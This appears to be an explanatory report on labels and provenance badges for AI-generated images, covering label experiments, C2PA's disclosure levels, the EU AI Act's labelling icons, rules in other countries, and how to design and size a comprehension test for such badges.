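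The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants. The label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False", though the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be chance. The second experiment, that December, had 4,356 participants and included a label that both described the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people. This label lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The combined effect of the description and the warning was no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and may have been smaller.

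A provenance record cannot support the harm labels, even though they may look better on these figures. To label a picture "False", a platform has to check the claim, and a signed file history doesn't do that. The policy paper *Labeling AI-Generated Content* likewise advises deciding first whether a label is meant to describe a process or prevent deception.

Participants also rated how informative their label was. In the second experiment, they rated "AI-Generated" much higher than "Misleading" for conveying how the image was made (by 0.65 standard deviations), as the researchers intended. They also rated it slightly higher for conveying whether the content was true or false (by 0.21), although the label doesn't mention truth. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" scored lowest on conveying whether the content was true. Every image was misleading, so participants who took the AI label to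 mean that the content was misleading were right. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people would draw the same conclusion about an honest AI illustration.

Clear wording also makes a platform's mistakes more convincing. In *It Works When It Works*, AI labels led people to think humans had played a smaller part in making a picture, whether or not AI had made it.

### Four levels of detail

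C2PA recommends that designers reveal a provenance record in four stages, so that most viewers see very little and investigators can see everything.

| Level | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | An icon or a few words to show that the file has Content Credentials, with a warning if they fail a check |
| 2 | A short summary, including the signer, any trusted timestamp, and how the file began |
| 3 | The full history, including edits and the other files used |
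| 4 | All the technical data, usually in a separate tool for journalists, lawyers and forensic experts |

C2PA's guidance gives no figures for how many people go beyond level 1. On the mock news site, only 2 to 6 per cent of people clicked for an explanation of a badge. Designers should therefore put any fact that prevents a serious mistake at level 1, especially whether the picture came from a camera or an AI generator. C2PA allows this but does not require it.

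The guidance has some good ideas for the deeper levels. Designers can highlight the edited part of a picture and separate facts "Recorded by the capture device" from those "Entered by the creator". A viewer could then see that a camera recorded the date but a person typed in the location.

One of C2PA's suggested warnings could make people doubt many honest photographs. If a photographer brightens a signed picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, C2PA suggests the message "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance", and wants viewers to see a sign of the problem at level 1. C2PA expects such gaps to be common until more software supports the standard, and "incomplete" records had this effect in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. "Edited in a program that kept no record" would describe the problem more plainly, but that wording would need testing too.

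### Does explaining the badge help?

Explanations are better at teaching people what a badge means than at stopping them from reading too much into it. Twitter's one-sentence definition helped more people connect the legacy check with identity. But in experiments by Geels and colleagues, an accurate explanation led people to rely on an identity badge when judging a stranger's claim.

Altay and Gilardi had more success by explaining what AI had done. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes their second study, in which they gave participants different definitions of "AI-generated". These ranged from the mildest, in which AI had only improved an article's clarity and style, to the strongest, in which it had chosen the topic and written everything. Participants became sceptical only if they read the strongest definition or none.

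These results are compatible because the explanations did different things. Geels and colleagues explained what a type of badge certified, which drew attention to the badge, while Altay and Gilardi's mild definition corrected a false assumption about how much work AI had done. This suggests that a short note about the specific file ("AI removed a lamp post") may be more useful than a general lesson about provenance. Readers would still have to trust whoever wrote the note, and a dishonest publisher could choose the mildest description.

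Longer notes are not necessarily better. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, advised the EU's drafters that too much information can lead people to ignore a warning altogether. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) mentions research in which long disclosures about AI tools and human oversight earned less trust from readers than brief labels did. That research and the news experiment, in which fuller panels raised trust, concerned different disclosures, so their results do not necessarily conflict. In any case, trust is a poor measure of whether people have understood a badge, because a correct reading should sometimes lower it.

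### The EU's common icon

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose clearly that they are made with AI, by the time people first see or hear them. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A separate rule requires companies that build AI generators to add hidden, machine-readable marks to their output. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that rule, according to PPC Land.

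A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The code comes with three free icons, which read "AI", "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED". The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives an authentic photograph of an empty apartment, furnished with AI, as an example of "modified" content. Organisations can use a different label if it meets the legal requirements.

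The Commission tested the icons before adopting them. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Bozza Codice di condotta su trasparenza contenuti IA* (2026) still said only that its drafters would "preferably test icons" before release. The final version, the European Commission's *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), reports user tests in several member states. Researchers measured whether people noticed and understood the icons, how authentic the content seemed, and trust. People noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear.

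That is encouraging, but the code gives no sample size or scores, and the methods and findings are to be published separately. It is also unclear what counted as a good result for trust. The code's drafters explain that labels should disclose how AI was involved, not rate whether content is trustworthy, so the icon would not necessarily have succeeded if it made people distrust a labelled picture's caption.

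The listed measures do not include what people infer from a missing icon. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) points out that the Act does not require a visible label for every use of AI. An AI picture of a dragon, for example, would not need one because the dragon is obviously imaginary. Europeans who learn that AI content carries an icon could therefore wrongly conclude that a picture without one involved no AI.

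Publishers may also have a financial reason to prefer one icon to another. PPC Land cites the law firm Bird & Bird, which notes that "generated" may imply that a work has no human author and so no copyright. Someone who wants to claim copyright in a picture therefore has an incentive to choose "modified", even when AI made nearly all of it.

The EU and C2PA give different advice on where to put their marks. The EU code asks publishers to embed the label in the content or use an equivalent, such as an overlay that appears to be on it. C2PA tells designers not to put its icon on top of the picture, because forgers could copy it. Both positions make sense, because an embedded AI label can survive a screenshot and few people want to fake one, while a forger has much more to gain from a fake Content Credentials icon. Somebody could still use a fake AI label to discredit a real photograph.

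Translation is another problem. The EU code normally requires the English letters "AI" but allows a national-language version where local law requires one. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has introduced a Slovenian set, described in *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI*. "UI" is the Slovenian abbreviation for AI, but in English it usually means "user interface". A translated icon needs its own test because people understood "artificial" differently across languages.

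### Rules outside the EU

*AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) describes rules in several other places. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) describes a disclosure law for AI providers with more than a million monthly users, a description that matches California's AI Transparency Act.

| Place | What the rules require | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video | In force since September 2025 |
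| India | Labels on AI content, including some advertising | Government issued final rules in February 2026 |
| New York | Labels on some advertising that uses AI | In force |
| California | Large AI providers must offer a visible label, add a hidden one and provide a free checking tool | Became law in September 2024 |

India's draft rules would have required a label to cover at least 10 per cent of a picture. A large label is harder to miss, but its size doesn't explain what it means. There is no sign that any of these governments first tested whether people understood a label, so the EU appears to be the exception.

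A signed provenance record may not satisfy such laws by itself. Rijo cites guidance from the advertising body IAB Austria that neither C2PA metadata nor Google's invisible watermark counts as the visible label that some advertisements need under EU law.

### A comprehension test

A useful test would measure whether people notice a badge, what they think it means and what they conclude from it. The questions should come in that order because each one draws more attention to the badge.

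1. **Noticing.** Participants browse an ordinary-looking feed without knowing that the study is about badges. Researchers then ask which marks they saw, and include one that was not there to catch guesses. Powers and colleagues used a similar disguise, telling people that their study was about how users judge the credibility of posts.
2. **Meaning.** Researchers show the badge and ask participants to explain it in their own words, before any list can suggest answers.
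3. **Conclusions.** Participants mark statements about origin, editing, identity, the truth of the claim and missing badges as "true", "false" or "don't know".
4. **Experience.** Researchers repeat the test after people have used the badge for several months.

Tests should measure whether users notice a badge separately from whether they understand it, because even a clear badge can be missed. Some participants in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues said they had missed the label at first, even though they saw only one post.

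Researchers should count "don't know" separately from wrong answers. Suppose a redesign cuts misreading from 52 to 42 per cent, but "don't know" rises from 10 to 20 per cent and correct answers stay at 38 per cent. The redesign has made some people less confident in a false belief, which may be worthwhile, but no more people understand what the badge means.

True-or-false questions also reward guessing. If 30 per cent of people know an answer and everyone else guesses, about 65 per cent will get it right. The "don't know" option reduces guessing, and the written answers help reveal it. Researchers should reverse some statements for a random half of participants, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

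A person's answers, taken together, can distinguish misreading from overextension. Someone who correctly answers the questions about origin, editing and identity, but thinks the badge proves the caption is true, has overextended it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* gives a good reason to ask about the picture and the claim separately, since labels can blur the distinction between them.

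### How many people would the test need?

Suppose a company wants to know whether adding words to its icon reduces misreading from 52 per cent, the figure for Twitter's blue check in January 2023, to 42 per cent. It would randomly show some people the old design and others the new one. The number needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

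Here *p*₁ is 0.52 and *p*₂ is 0.42. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, which means that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The calculation is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2496 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 387

A slightly more exact formula gives 390 people per group, or 780 for two designs. A survey of 299 people, split between two designs, could reliably detect only a fall of about 16 points or more.

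Smaller improvements take far larger samples to detect. To detect a fall from 52 to 47 per cent, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group. Studies that measure what people conclude while browsing also need larger samples, because some participants may not notice the badge. If only half notice it, a ten-point improvement among them becomes a five-point improvement overall.

The repeat test also needs spare participants. If a quarter drop out, researchers must start with 520 per group to finish with 390. They should also recruit new people for the second round, because the first test will have taught the original participants what to look for. Ideally, the platform would hide the badge from a random group of users in the meantime, much as Google did with company names in Chrome. Otherwise, news coverage could improve people's understanding and researchers would wrongly attribute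 the improvement to the badge.

### The statements applied to one badge

LinkedIn puts a "CR" badge on images with verified Content Credentials. According to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, users who select the badge can see who issued the credentials, when the file was made, which camera or program produced it, and whether generative AI was used.

Imagine that a LinkedIn user called Dana Reed posts a picture of a flooded street with the caption "The river burst its banks this morning". It has a CR badge. The panel names a camera, gives a date three years ago and lists a software company as the issuer. Researchers could show people the post and panel and ask about these statements:

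| Subject | Statement | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An AI-generated picture can have this badge. | True | AI generators can sign their output too. |
| Editing | The badge means that nobody has edited the picture. | False | A valid record can include edits. |
| Identity | The badge means that LinkedIn has confirmed who Dana Reed is. | False | The credentials belong to the picture, not the account. |
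| Signer | The panel shows which organisation issued the credentials. | True | It names the software company. |
| Truth | The badge confirms that the river flooded this morning. | False | The caption is not part of the signed record, and the date contradicts it. |
| Absence | A genuine photograph can appear on LinkedIn without this badge. | True | Many cameras don't create records, and files can lose them. |

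All the statements are about what the badge means or shows, not whether the picture is real. If researchers asked "Is this picture real?", a careful person might answer "don't know" because they understood the badge.

Scoring the written answers requires similar care. "It shows where the picture came from" is correct, and "LinkedIn has fact-checked it" is a misreading. "It's a real photo" is ambiguous, because the person may have misread the icon or seen a camera listed in the panel. To find out which, researchers could ask what the person would think if the same icon appeared on another picture.

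The test questions must change with the badge. For the EU's "AI MODIFIED" icon, the statement about a missing icon should be "A picture without this icon may still have been made with AI", which is true. Asking whether a genuine photograph can appear without the icon would be too easy, because people who trust every unlabelled picture would also answer correctly.
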